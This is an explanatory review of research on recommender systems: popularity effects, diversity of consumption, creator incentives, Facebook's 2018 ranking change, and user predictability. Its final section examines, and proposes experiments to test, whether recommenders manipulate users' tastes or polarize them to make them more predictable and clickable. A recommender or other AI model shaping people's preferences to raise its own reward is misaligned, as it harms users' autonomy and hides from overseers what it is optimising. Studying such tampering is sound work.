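Three years earlier, Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had tested how visible popularity affects real people. The experiment, often called Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

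One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these people among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so that they could watch the same market develop eight times.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group that saw no counts. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. The songs that were most popular in the group without counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

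Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger signal of what other people liked. Position may also have contributed, because people tend to start at the top of a list, where the most downloaded songs now appeared.

A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

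Music Lab tested a public popularity count, which is the same for everyone, so its results apply more directly to charts and view counts than to personalized recommendations. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) tested personalized recommendations in an experiment with 1,138,238 users of a large North American retailer. Some users got recommendations based on what similar customers had viewed or bought, while others got none. The recommendations reduced aggregate diversity, more so when based on purchases than on views.

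Niche products still sold more than they would have without recommendations. They lost market share only because popular products gained more. For example, if recommendations raise a niche product's sales from 10 to 12 and a hit's from 100 to 150, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9% to 7%. The market share of niche products can therefore fall even as more people discover them. However, the retailer sold many kinds of goods, and people may respond differently to recommendations when an extra film or song costs them nothing.

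### The Netflix holdback experiment

Fleder and Hosanagar's argument depends on how much a system can learn from limited data. Later recommenders learn more from the same data, which may weaken the bias towards hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a holdback experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025.

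The updates withheld from the control group included changes to the models that rank titles and to the weight that training gives to different user actions. None was designed to favour titles based on their popularity.

The researchers divided titles into the most-played 5%, the next 45% and the bottom half. The updates moved recommendations and viewing away from the top group and mostly towards the middle one, with little change at the bottom. The overall effects were:

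| Measure | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |

Concentration here is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of every title's squared share. If 1,000 titles were equally popular, the index would be 0.001. The 1.2% fall in the concentration of viewing would be like increasing the number of equally popular titles from 1,000 to about 1,012. The 5.7% fall in the concentration of recommendations would be like increasing it to about 1,060, so viewing changed much less than the recommendations did.

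These effects are small, but they come from only two months of routine updates. They also show that Netflix didn't need to make viewing more uniform to increase engagement, since people watched slightly more as their viewing spread over more titles. Subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour or to the end, and on average the titles suited them about as well as before.

Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to the bias that Fleder and Hosanagar described. When a system can't predict who would like a less popular title, it recommends hits instead. Better software can use the same viewing records to predict who would like a moderately popular documentary, but titles in the bottom half still have too few viewers for better software to help much. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The formal model assumes that better software helps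 most with titles in the middle, so it necessarily predicts the pattern.

The experiment compared an algorithm with a slightly older one. Both groups received personalized recommendations, so it can't show whether personalization as a whole has made viewing more or less concentrated. The researchers measured how viewing was spread over titles, but not how similar subscribers were to one another. They all worked for Netflix, which benefits from evidence that its software helps people find less obvious titles.

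### Comparing Netflix with other ways of recommending

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) compares the current recommender with alternatives that differ more from it. It uses a statistical model of viewing, built from data on two million American subscribers and about 7,000 titles. The model predicts what each person would watch based on their viewing history and the titles on their home page, so the researchers could change the recommendations in the model and estimate what people would watch instead.

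Ranking titles by popularity would reduce engagement by 12% and make consumption much less diverse. Going back to matrix factorization, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier, would reduce engagement by 4% and also greatly reduce diversity. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and increase diversity only slightly.

The last comparison comes closest to a Netflix whose recommendations don't favor hits. If the estimate is right, Netflix's current personalized recommendations cause little of the concentration in viewing. The estimate assumes that, after controlling for the model's data on users and titles, the remaining variation in recommendations is unrelated to what people would have watched anyway. A separate randomized experiment supports the model's predictions about how people substitute one kind of title for another, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted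 and measured values. But these researchers also had financial ties to Netflix. The model takes people's viewing histories as given, so if years of recommendations had already made people's tastes more alike, random recommendations in the model would not undo that.

### Narrowing over two simulated years

Most of these results compare groups at the end of a test or average over its whole length. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* that such comparisons can mislead, because someone who follows recommendations may have more varied consumption than someone who doesn't, even if their own consumption becomes less varied over time.

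The researchers started with real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulated two more years with eight kinds of recommender. Simulated users picked each item from the recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers retrained the recommender every month and tested adoption rates from 0 to 100%.

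At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had more varied listening, and the same pattern was weaker in the Amazon data. But Amazon purchases as a whole generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The overlap between Amazon customers more than doubled with some recommenders. On Last.fm it rose by 15% at most, and with one recommender it fell slightly.

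When the researchers instead followed each simulation month by month, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. With higher adoption, people's consumption started out more varied but then narrowed in a similar way.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the feedback loop, but it also happened when the adoption rate was zero and nobody followed recommendations. The simulation's rules for independent choices could explain this. Of the items users considered, 40% came from those they had already consumed most often and another 40% from those most popular with everyone, so simulated users would tend to repeat themselves with or without a recommender.

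The measure of individual diversity may also contribute. It is a Gini coefficient of how often a user has consumed each item they have tried. Suppose a woman plays her favourite song and one new song every day. After one day, she has played two songs once each, so her coefficient is 0. After ten days it is 0.41, because she has played her favourite ten times and ten other songs once each. After 100 days it is 0.49. If the researchers calculated the coefficient from a growing history like this, as their definition suggests, her listening would appear to become less diverse even though she kept discovering music at the same rate.

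The study is right that a comparison at one point in time can't show how people are changing. But the long-run decline it reports is weak evidence that recommenders cause individual consumption to narrow.

### Charts and countries

Music charts go back much further than data from streaming platforms. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, measured the variety of album charts by dividing the number of different albums that appeared in a year by the number of chart places that year. In the United States and Germany, the ratio rose from about 0.075 in 1990 to 0.2 in 2014–15. For a weekly top 100, which has 5,200 places a year, that is an increase from about 390 albums to 1,040. The British and Dutch charts had no pronounced trend over their whole histories, though their variety also rose in the last two decades of the data.

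At the end of 2014, the main American chart began to count streams as well as sales, and variety, which had been rising, began to fall. The British and Dutch charts showed similar but smaller effects when they added streaming, but the German chart did not.

Switching from sales to streams can make a music chart less varied even if people's listening stays the same. If 10,000 people buy an album in January and play it all year, a sales chart counts them only in January, while a chart based on streams counts them every week. The album stays in the streaming chart longer, which leaves less room for others. A less varied chart therefore isn't enough to show that streaming made taste more uniform.

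The earlier rise isn't evidence of diverging tastes either. Schneider and Gros interpret it as a sign that culture is speeding up, since albums now come and go faster. If everyone in a country listened to the same 100 albums one week and all switched to another 100 the next, the chart would be as varied as possible even though everyone was listening to the same music. The music in the charts could also become more alike while turnover rises, but *The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015) found no steady trend toward uniformity in American chart songs between 1960 and 2010.

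Differences between countries are more direct evidence about whether the tastes of different groups are converging. *Exploring patterns in European singles charts* (2015) compared 12 national charts across what it calls the analogue, digital and internet eras. The charts differed hugely in the analogue era, became similar in the digital era and partly diverged again in the internet era. The paper suggests that European integration may explain the convergence.

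National tastes also differed outside Europe. *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (2019) analysed about 800 million plays by 53,000 Last.fm users in 47 countries and found that the popular artists they listened to differed substantially between countries. The study covers a single period, so it can't show whether these differences were growing or shrinking. These chart and country studies also date from 2019 or earlier, so they don't cover the effects of newer feeds.

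### Catalogues, marketing and playlists

Even a clear trend in what people listen to would not show that algorithms had caused it, because other things changed at the same time, including the size of the catalogue. Suppose a service has ten songs with ten plays each, then adds ten more songs that get one play each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.41, indicating that listening has become more concentrated, but the Herfindahl–Hirschman index falls from 0.100 to 0.083, indicating that it has become less so. Both measures change even though the original songs are played as much as before, and they could change this way on a service with no recommender.

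Marketing can also concentrate attention. In the 1960s, 70s and 80s, hardly any album entered the charts at number one, and a typical number-one album took a month or more to get there. By the 2010s, an album that didn't start at number one had little chance of reaching it. Schneider and Gros attribute an album's first position partly to its publicity campaign. A recommender that learns from listening has little data on an album in its first week, so a debut at number one probably depends more on publicity and existing fans than on recommendations.

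Playlists are harder to separate from algorithms because the two often appear side by side in the same app. An editor who puts a song on a playlist with a million followers makes those followers' listening more alike without personalizing anything. The "programmed" listening that Anderson and colleagues studied on Spotify included both, so its lower diversity can't be attributed to personalization alone.

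The share of viewing that starts with a recommendation doesn't measure the algorithm's effect either, because many people would have found something to watch anyway, often the same title. Aridor and colleagues report that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix, but in the model by Zielnicki and colleagues, replacing personalized recommendations with random ones reduces engagement by only 16%.

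Experiments deal with these problems better than trend data does. Both groups in the Netflix holdback had the same catalogue and were exposed to the same publicity campaigns, so only the updates can explain the average difference between them. Such an experiment can't measure a slow change that affects both groups, such as a studio making different films because of what the algorithm promotes.

### Concentrated consumption and converging preferences

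The Music Lab experiment shows most clearly why concentrated consumption isn't proof of converging preferences. The researchers randomly assigned people to separate "worlds", so tastes were on average the same in each. Yet downloads were more concentrated in worlds where people could see download counts, and different songs were most popular in different worlds. Someone who looked at only one world might have concluded that people there especially liked its most popular song.

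People with different tastes may choose the same thing because they have heard of it, because it is at the top of a list, or because they want to talk about it with friends. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, consumers with permanently different tastes bought increasingly similar products.

Researchers could measure convergence in taste by repeating the part of Music Lab that hid download counts, every few years, with new participants and the same unfamiliar songs. If people's ratings agreed more closely each time, their tastes would probably be converging, whatever was happening in the charts. Giving the same test to both groups in a long holdback experiment would show whether the recommender had contributed.

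Preferences could also converge while consumption spreads out. Suppose a woman who used to watch comedies and a man who used to watch westerns both come to love Korean thrillers. If the platform recommends different thrillers to each of them, its records may show no title that both have watched, even though their tastes have converged. The fall in concentration on Netflix therefore doesn't show that tastes are diverging, just as a list of blockbusters doesn't show that they are converging.

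## Do creators change what there is to like?

Recommender systems may also influence taste through creators, an effect that holdback experiments like the one at Netflix can't detect. A ranking algorithm favours certain features, creators supply more of them, and people form their tastes from what is then available. This can happen without the software modelling anyone's preferences, and a myopic system can start it.

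### Two creators and a hundred viewers

Suppose 60 viewers like one kind of video, A, and 40 like another, B. Two creators each choose one kind to make and earn one unit per viewer. The recommender matches viewers to videos accurately, and viewers who can't find what they like watch nothing. If both creators make A, they split its audience and earn 30 each. Either could earn 40 by switching to B, so both kinds get made.

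Now suppose the recommender misjudges B's fans and sends 30 of them to A. If both creators make A, each gets 45 of the 90 viewers. A creator who switched to B would reach only 10 people, so neither makes B.

A much smaller error would also be enough. If the system sends m of B's fans to A, two creators making A earn (60 + m)/2 each, while one who switches to B earns 40 − m, so B disappears once m reaches 7. B can disappear even when the recommender makes no errors, if B's fans would watch A when there was no B. If all of them would, two creators making A would earn 50 each, more than the 40 that either could earn by switching to B.

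So far only the supply has changed. B's fans still like B and would return to it if somebody made it. But suppose that after years of watching A, seven of them come to prefer it, so that A has 67 fans and B has 33. The company then fixes its recommender. The two creators making A now earn 33.5 each, and either would earn 33 by switching to B, so neither switches. The temporary error has permanently removed B because tastes adapted to the supply.

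### When do creators specialize?

Theorists usually study such choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no creator can gain by changing alone. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, assume that creators want as much exposure as possible and that users' tastes never change. As in matrix factorization, the recommender gives each item a score for each user. The chance that a user sees item i is:

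P(i) ∝ e^(score of i / τ)

The system nearly always shows the best match when the parameter τ is close to zero, and explores other options more often when τ is high.

Hron and colleagues prove that if τ is high enough and all creators make the same broadly appealing item, aimed at the average user, a creator has almost nothing to gain by making something else. When τ is low, creators tend to find a niche and defend it, though they may also keep changing what they make indefinitely.

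Suppose ten creators compete for 100 viewers, and each viewer watches one item. A and B point at right angles to each other, and all ten creators make a blend that points at the average taste. The blend scores 0.83 with A's fans and 0.55 with B's, and each creator gets 10 views. Pure B would score 1 with B's fans and 0 with A's. If τ is 0.1, a creator who switches to pure B reaches 91% of B's fans and gets about 36 views. If τ is 1, the same creator reaches only 15% of B's fans and gets 8.7 views, including a few from A's fans.

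Creators' responses to the algorithm complicate the case for exploration. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that chose at random changed users' interests much more slowly than the other recommenders did. But too much randomness keeps niche creators from reaching their audience, and they may stop making niche content.

Hron and colleagues also computed equilibria for real users of MovieLens and Last.fm, with 10 or 100 simulated creators. At a τ of 1, the creators clustered together, as the theory predicts. When the recommender described tastes with 50 numbers instead of 3, the content creators made for MovieLens more strongly favoured men, who make up 71% of the users in that dataset. In the model, creators know exactly how the system works and can make any item they like, whereas real creators have to learn by trial and error.

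Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, leave out exploration and add the cost of quality. The recommender always shows each user the best match. Each creator chooses a genre, represented by a direction, and a quality, represented by a length, and earns:

profit = users won − quality^β

The exponent β, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Take two equally large groups of users whose tastes are at right angles. To be worth as much to both groups as a specialist item is to one, a blended item needs √2 times the quality, so it costs 2^(β/2) times as much. Two specialist items cost twice as much as one. The blend is therefore the cheaper way to serve everyone when β is below 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which all creators make the same genre exists only up to this threshold. If the two groups'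 tastes are at an angle θ, the threshold is:

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

At 60° it is 4, because it is easier to please both groups at once. The number of creators makes no difference.

Creators in this model may all make the same thing even though the recommender makes no errors, so a uniform supply doesn't prove that the software has misjudged people. Users' tastes are also fixed here, but the formula suggests what would happen if they changed. Suppose β is 3 and the groups' tastes start at right angles, so creators make several genres. If those tastes moved to within 60° of each other, creators could settle on one genre, which might bring the groups closer still.

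Under the same formula, an AI tool that halved the cost of every video would not change the threshold, because β measures how steeply costs rise, not how high they are. Creators would be more likely to converge if the tool lowered β, so that making a video good in every respect cost little more than making one good in a single respect.

A platform may also deliberately send viewers to content they don't like. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, analyse an ad-funded platform that uses exposure to motivate creators. Even when the platform knows exactly what viewers like, the algorithm that is best for the platform recommends some content that viewers would be better off not watching, because the attention encourages creators to produce more. As creators' ability rises, their exposure expands from viewers who like their category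 to viewers who prefer another. In the two-creator example, the platform would send B's fans to A to reward A's creators.

### Quality and clickbait

Creators also choose how to attract attention. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), each creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of cheap tricks, g, such as clickbait or offensive language. In the main example:

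engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is below 1, so tricks take less effort than quality, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a video made with no effort. Users watch a video only if its value isn't negative, and the platform recommends whichever of the videos they would watch gets the most engagement.

Let t and α both be 1. A creator who invests nothing in quality can add one unit of tricks before users stop watching, which gives an engagement of 1. A creator who provides half a unit of quality can add 1.5 units of tricks, which raises engagement to 2. Higher-quality videos therefore contain more clickbait, and both videos in this example are worth zero to the user.

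Immorlica and colleagues checked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated tweets in their feeds by how angry each author seemed. The researchers used anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a form of engagement, so the correlations may show only that angry tweets get more likes.

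Surprisingly, if all users in the model have the same tolerance for tricks, they watch lower-quality content when tricks take more effort to add. Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator, who will never put in more effort than that. When γ, which sets how much effort tricks take, is 0.1, a creator who adds as many tricks as users will accept can reach a quality of at most 0.82. When γ is 0.5, the tricks use up more of the creator's effort and the limit falls to 0.33. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.

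If α is also positive, these users would be better off with random recommendations. Random recommendations reward neither quality nor tricks, so creators put no effort into their videos, which are still worth α to the user. When the platform rewards engagement, creators compete by adding tricks until their videos are barely worth watching. This result can reverse when users differ in tolerance.

Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. If users vary widely in how much clickbait they will accept, each creator does best by targeting one type of user. Because that audience is small, creators invest little in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which a platform would get more engagement if it ranked by quality instead, though real platforms can't observe quality directly.

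Users' engagement can rise even if their preferences stay the same, when creators find better ways to attract it. A researcher who saw only the increase in engagement might wrongly conclude that the recommender had made users easier to satisfy.

### Payment rules in music and video

Creators respond to how a platform pays them as well as to how it ranks their work. Streaming services pay for a stream only after 30 seconds, according to Newser's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. An hour of three-minute songs earns 20 payments, compared with 15 for four-minute songs, so the payment rule rewards shorter songs whatever the recommender does. In the same report, a Grammy-winning producer said that all songs now have to be under three minutes and 15 seconds.

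Songs have become shorter. In early 2019, the average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, lasted three and a half minutes, 20 seconds less than five years earlier, according to *Songs Are Getting Shorter. Blame the Economics of Streaming Music* (Morris, 2019). *Why Songs Seem Shorter* (Chien, 2025) reports that the average song on Spotify's charts lasted about three minutes in 2024, 30 seconds less than in 2019.

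However, songs began getting shorter long before streaming, so its payment rules can't have started the decline, though they may have kept it going. Statista's *The Shorter the Song, the Sweeter the Stream?* shows that the average length fell from 4 minutes 19 seconds for songs released in 1990 to 3 minutes 17 seconds for those released in 2020. Songs from 1930 were only two seconds shorter on average than those from 2020.

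Song introductions have also become shorter. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin studied songs that reached the American top ten between 1986 and 2015 and found that the time before the singing starts fell from more than 20 seconds to about five (Moscaritolo, 2017). A short introduction might stop listeners from skipping a song before it earns anything. But when Léveillé Gauvin compared artists' most-streamed songs on Spotify with their least-streamed ones, the popular songs did not fit the pattern any better.

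The evidence from YouTube is stronger because it comes from a natural experiment, in which a change outside the creators' control affected some more than others. YouTube allowed only one advertising break in videos shorter than ten minutes but any number in longer ones. Many creators didn't know this until November 2015, when a new tool made it obvious. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used about a million videos by German creators to study what happened when they made longer videos and could show more advertisements.

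Creators who lengthened their videos may have cared more about money than those who didn't. Kerkhof therefore predicted who would lengthen their videos from how close each creator's typical video had been to ten minutes before the change. The opportunity to show more advertisements lowered the probability that a creator would make mainstream content by about 20 percentage points, roughly half its starting level. The effect came only from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who had the most to gain.

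Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers consider the annoyance of advertisements when choosing what to watch. A creator who makes the same videos as everyone else will lose viewers to rivals who show fewer advertisements, so creators have a reason to find a niche, where they can show more and keep their audience. Kerkhof contrasts this with a study by Sun and Zhu of a Chinese blogging site, where sharing advertising revenue led bloggers to write about more popular topics. The advertisements there were unobtrusive, so bloggers had no such reason to avoid competition. Paying creators for attention can therefore make content either more varied or more uniform, even if the ranking algorithm stays the same.

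### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Ranking affects income less directly, and creators often have to guess what an algorithm favours. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators believed that algorithms promote provocative content and adjusted their work accordingly. Even mistaken beliefs of this kind can change what creators make.

Facebook's best-known ranking change made some of the rewards fairly clear. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would promote "meaningful social interactions". Internally, it gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on company documents. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between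 users, but the documents show that the company was also worried about falling engagement.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, they would have carried the same weight as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

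Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

This is unusually direct testimony that an algorithm changed what people made, but it comes from organizations with reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer to blame software for its own attacks. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, not a count of its posts. *Patterns of Negative Campaigning in Europe* analysed 8,153 posts by parties in twelve countries during the 2019 European election campaign. Parties published fewer negative posts than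 positive or neutral ones, although people shared the negative ones more. So parties could gain more shares by going negative, but on the whole they had not become as negative as the Polish party said it had.

Publishers can adapt quickly. When the website LittleThings learned that Facebook was about to demote stories with overly sensational headlines, two of its staff stayed up all night rewriting the headlines of every story scheduled for the next day, Digiday reported. Creators who can't adapt may disappear. LittleThings, which published mostly feel-good stories for women, closed at the end of February 2018. Its chief executive said unpaid traffic from Facebook had fallen by 75%, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Facebook Friends?*. An algorithm can therefore change what is available even if the surviving publishers don't change what they make.

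Some publishers may have blamed the wrong update, though. In December 2017, a few weeks before it promoted posts by friends and family, Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that urge people to like, share or comment. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compared the visits that 136 news sites received from Facebook with those from Twitter, which had made no such change. After the demotion, visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to those from Twitter, and newer sites lost more. Promoting posts by friends and family had no measurable effect.

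Chiou and Tucker's data end in March 2018, so they miss any later losses. The 14% figure is also uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level, and when they tested for an effect in November 2017, before either update, they found a larger fall, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also measured how many people visited the sites, not whether the sites published different stories.

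*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that later ranking changes again made news less visible on Facebook. It notes that researchers need to control for changes in the supply of news, because people may react to fewer news posts simply because publishers are posting less.

### From supply to taste

Facebook's 2018 change reached users and creators at the same time, so it could also reveal effects on the audience. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) use survey data from Italy and the United States and conclude that the change contributed to ideological extremism and affective polarization. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to tracing the full path from ranking, through what creators post, to users' preferences, but it covers political attitudes rather than taste. A change in attitudes alone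 also doesn't show whether parties had started posting different things or Facebook had promoted different posts from the same supply.

Guess and colleagues found in 2023 that reshared posts on Facebook had no detectable short-term effect on political beliefs. Both results can be right, because an experiment on individual users gives publishers and parties no reason to adapt. The difference might also be due to other political events in Italy and the United States.

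Users' behaviour can also look like a change in taste when it isn't one. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) analysed how often American Facebook users reshared news articles they had seen. After the 2018 change, they became more likely to reshare articles from outlets that matched their politics and less likely to favour those that didn't. Shaw accounted for which articles people had seen, so a change in the feed alone can't explain this.

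Shaw's explanation is that Facebook had begun to show reshared posts mostly to people with similar views. Users could expect more approval and less criticism, so they became bolder about sharing articles they already agreed with. Their political beliefs don't change in Shaw's model. Similarly, a party might post more attacks because attacks now bring it more attention, and its supporters might share more of them, without anyone liking attacks more than before.

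None of these studies of creators measures whether the audience's taste has changed. The three models of competition assume taste is fixed. Kerkhof measured which videos people made, and Chiou and Tucker measured visits to news sites. Experiments on repeated exposure suggest that people may come to like a style because they encounter it more often, but the experiments don't show whether this happens when a whole market changes.

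Researchers could test this with a ranking change that affected creators working in one language but not another. Before the change, people in both audiences would rate the same set of videos, some in the style the new algorithm favours and some in the old style, without seeing rankings or view counts. A year or two later, new samples from both audiences would rate the same videos. If the favoured style had gained more in the audience whose creators had adapted, the change in what creators made would probably have changed that audience's tastes.

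Researchers have to collect the first ratings before an algorithm change, but those outside the platform rarely know when one is coming. Chiou and Tucker describe an Australian proposal that would require platforms to give news businesses 28 days' notice of major algorithm changes. The same notice would give researchers time to collect those ratings.

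## Do deployed recommenders gain by making users more predictable?

Russell argues that recommender systems already in use owe part of their success to having made their users more predictable. Clicks can also rise without any change in what people like, as when a creator writes a better headline. If Russell is right, a platform's forecasts should get better the longer people use it, but forecasts also improve when users stay exactly the same.

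### Better forecasts of an unchanged user

Suppose a man clicks on 70% of football clips and always will. The app forecasts his next response from the average of n past responses, and the penalty for each forecast is the squared error. The expected penalty is:

0.7 × 0.3 × (1 + 1/n)

The forecast error is 0.42 after one response, 0.231 after ten and 0.212 after a hundred, so it roughly halves even though the man hasn't changed. It can't fall below 0.21, because his clicks are partly random. If he came to click on 90% of football clips, the lowest possible error would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Russell's claim is about this lower limit, whereas more data only brings the error closer to it.

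Forecasts also improve when the app shows him clips for which his response is easier to predict. Suppose he clicks on half of all chess clips. A system that guesses the likelier response to each clip is right 70% of the time about football and 50% of the time about chess, so it is right 60% of the time on an even mix. If the app stops showing chess, its accuracy rises to 70%. From the app's records alone, the man would seem to have become more predictable.

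### A direct test

To rule out these explanations, a platform would have to keep the amount of data and the choice of items fixed. It could randomly assign new users to its usual recommender or to a feed with no personalization, and leave them there for a year. In the first and last weeks, everyone would get the same randomly chosen videos. For each of those weeks, researchers would train a forecasting model on each person's first 200 responses, using only that week's data, then test it on the next 100. If the forecasts improved more over the year in the personalized group, personalization had made those people more predictable. The comparison group matters because people's tastes may settle anyway as they get older or get to know an app.

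The researchers would also have to check that users were still clicking, since a user who loses interest in everything is easy to predict but worth nothing to the platform.

Even a clear rise in both clicks and accuracy could be a by-product of showing people what they already click on. We would still need to know whether the recommender's choices depend on their effect on users. Reallyeli's experiment from the 2021 forum thread tests this by checking whether the algorithm gives up clicks now to polarize people. It is hard to run because the platform would first need a separate experiment to find out which items polarize people. A system may also give up clicks by mistake, as the topic B example showed.

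Reallyeli also asks what training would have selected if users hadn't changed. A second test, based on that question, would approximate the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited user tampering. A company would train two copies of a recommender. The first would get credit for every click a user makes in the three months after a recommendation. The second would get credit for the later clicks of a similar user who never received that recommendation, so changing a user would not increase its credit. If only the first copy gave up immediate clicks to show certain items, the effect on users' later behaviour would explain the difference. That effect could still be loyalty to the app or the discovery of a good series, so the company would also need the weeks of identical videos to check whether tastes had changed.

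### Are extreme or narrow tastes easier to predict?

Russell's premise about extremism depends on who is being compared with whom. Suppose three people see equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts:

| User | Clicks on left-wing posts | Clicks on right-wing posts | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed left-winger | 80% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Moderate who follows politics | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
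| Moderate who ignores politics | 2% | 2% | 0.02 |

The left-winger is much easier to predict than the moderate who follows politics, as Russell supposes. But the person who ignores politics is the easiest to predict, and there are probably many such people, since users rarely engage with the posts they see.

The left-winger is the most profitable of the three because their click rate, 80%, is the highest in the table. But that rate comes from liking something strongly, and people can like centrist news or gardening just as strongly.

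The Spotify ranking experiment by Anderson and colleagues suggests that narrow tastes are easier to serve, at least within a week. On Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that targeting recommendations to the right people helps moderately popular titles most. Very popular titles appeal to nearly everyone anyway, and the least popular may be too obscure for the software to find their audience. If so, a recommender that could choose its users' tastes would gain little by making them obscure. It would do better if its users all loved one fairly popular genre. Neither study compares people with extreme views to people with moderate ones.

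It is also unclear whether people's tastes narrow as they use recommenders. Nguyen and colleagues studied the film site MovieLens in 2014 and found that the films users were exposed to became slightly less varied over time. Variety fell less among users who followed the site's recommendations than among other users, so the recommendations probably weren't the main cause. However, people who follow recommendations may differ in other ways, and critics have objected that the study left out moderately active users.

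### The barrier to exit on Amazon

If a company profits from predictable customers, it might make their tastes harder to change. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, Rystrøm (2023) looked for signs of this in Amazon's book reviews. The theory comes from Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism", in which competition pushes companies from predicting behaviour towards shaping it.

The measure is the *barrier to exit*, which Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, introduced as the effort a user must make before a system recognizes that their preference has changed. Rystrøm calculates it from ratings. In each period, a user gets a score for each category of book:

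score = Σ (relevance of the book to the category × stars given)

Suppose a woman gives five stars to a thriller with a relevance of 1 and four stars to a horror novel with a relevance of 0.5. Her thriller score is 5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 7. Her normal range is the average of her recent scores, plus or minus two standard deviations. Her preference counts as changed if her score goes from above this range to below it, and her barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between. If her scores are 20, 9, 8, 7 and 0, and only the 20 is above her range at the time and only the 0 is below it, the barrier is 9 + 8 + 7 = 24. It would be higher if she took longer to change or reviewed more thrillers along the way.

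From about 51 million ratings by roughly 15 million people between 1998 and 2018, Rystrøm found 50,626 reviewers with a measurable change. The barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. This estimate accounts for differences between users and between categories, and for how many books people rated during each change.

Rystrøm concedes that the sample is biased. Only people with more than 20 ratings could enter it, so the result describes unusually active reviewers, not Amazon's customers in general. The definition also excludes anyone whose tastes became completely fixed, since they would never cross both limits, so the most extreme cases of the harm in question are missing. It also misses the easiest exits, because a user who goes straight from above the range to below it has no scores in between to add up. The average could therefore rise or fall because different people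 entered the sample.

The score's meaning is also in doubt. A one-star review raises it by up to one point, so a reader who hates five thrillers gets the same thriller score as one who loves a single thriller. People can leave the sample's "thriller" phase just because they stop writing reviews. Rystrøm notes that Amazon reviews are public and meant partly to help other shoppers, while the recommender probably learns mainly from what people browse and buy.

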